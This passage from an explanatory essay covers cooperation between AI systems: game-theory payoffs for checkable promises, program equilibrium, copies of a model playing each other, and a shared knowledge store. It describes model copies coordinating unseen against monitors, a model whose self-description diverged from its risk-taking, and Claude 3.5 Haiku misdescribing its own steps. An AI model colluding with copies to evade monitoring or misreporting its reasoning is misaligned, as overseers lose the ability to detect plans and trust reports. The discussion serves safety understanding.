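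The large effect may have another explanation. The schema networks also had a mask that set some of their attention scores to zero, and the recordings included its effects. Scrambling may be easier to notice in a pattern with many zeros. A network with the mask but no training in self-prediction would have been a useful control.

In Farrell and colleagues' last experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for each new pixel and lost points when both chose the same one, so each had to anticipate the other. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner stayed cautious. The researchers think this happened because the partner with the schema had become easier to predict.

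All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and none of them could report anything in words. Predictability also helps only among partners with shared goals, whereas a poker player who becomes easier to read will lose money.

### Promises that others can check

When goals conflict, a system may need to convince others of what it will do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

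| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

If a language model announces "I will cooperate" and the other system can't check this, the announcement shouldn't affect the other system's decision, because a model that planned to defect would also have reason to say it.

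Now suppose B can check A's announcement with a method that is right with probability q, and that B cooperates only if the check indicates that A will. If A cooperates, it earns 3 with probability q and otherwise nothing. If A defects, it earns 5 when the check is wrong and 1 when it is right. Cooperating pays if

3q > 5(1 − q) + q

which means that q must be above 5/7, or about 71%. With a check that is right 90% of the time, A expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. With one that is right 60% of the time, A expects 1.8 and 2.6, and should defect.

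This takes B's rule for granted. Once B knows that A will cooperate, B could earn 5 by defecting, so A needs a way to check B's rule as well. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described the limiting case, called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both earn 3. A player who submits anything else against it earns at most 1.

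These programs only need to be able to compare two texts, which doesn't require introspection. Checking makes cooperation rational, and B could check A without asking it anything, by looking at A's record or running a copy of A. A self-report is useful if it makes checking easier, for instance by stating a rule that B can test on a few cases. To state such a rule, A has to know what it will do. An honest model could still break its promise if its self-description had little to do with its behaviour, as when researchers steered models to describe themselves as cautious while the models took more risks.

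Language models are a long way from program equilibrium. Anyone can read the weights of an open model, but nobody can tell from them whether the model will cooperate. Two models with the same weights can also have different prompts, so a full comparison would have to include the prompts.

### Playing against a copy

If two copies of a model receive exactly the same input and always choose their highest-scoring token, they will make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy then gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. If the copies make the same choice only with probability q, the expected payoffs are the same as in the previous calculation, and a model that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's should cooperate when q is above 5/7. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

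Copies of a model tend to agree in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' debates, five copies of Qwen gave an average of 1.45 different answers per question in the first round, and five copies of Llama gave 1.92, even though the system picked their tokens at random from the likelier ones. But these questions had right answers, so agreement is expected, and the figures don't show how often copies would match in a game with conflicting interests.

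This similarity worries safety researchers because developers may run many copies of a model and have some monitor the others. Copies that reason alike might arrive at the same plan without communicating, so a person reading their messages would find no evidence of it. A model with accurate self-knowledge could be better at coordinating this way, because what it knew about its own dispositions would also be true of its copies. But copies with different tasks and instructions see different text, and each would have to guess what the others had seen.

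### Passing knowledge on

Systems can also cooperate over time, when one uses what another has learned. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that developers replace AI agents within months, and that much of what an agent has learned disappears with it. They propose a shared store of explicit knowledge that doesn't belong to any one agent.

They count knowledge as explicit only if it exists in a medium separate from the agent, where others can read, cite and revise it. A fact that a model could state but hasn't written down would still be implicit. They list six advantages of explicit knowledge: others can inspect it, edit it, combine it with other knowledge, pass it on, test it, and trace where it came from.

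Each entry in the store would be a record with five parts:

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

Here c is the content, f is its format, C is the conditions under which it holds, π is its source, and ρ is its status, including how much confidence it deserves. For example, an agent that shops online might record that if a checkout times out after payment, it should check the order history before trying again. The entry would also list the websites where this works and the attempts that support it. A later agent could then correct the advice for one website without any retraining.

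The paper argues a position and reports no experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier hand-built knowledge bases were expensive and remained incomplete. They call for a comparison with agents that just read the raw records of earlier work.

Cooperation between systems mostly requires knowledge about the world rather than introspection. A self-report can be useful even when it is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing steps it hadn't used, but another system could have followed those steps and got the right answer. False explanations are more of a problem after a failure. If an agent blames a website for a mistake in its own reasoning, its successors will avoid the website and repeat the mistake.
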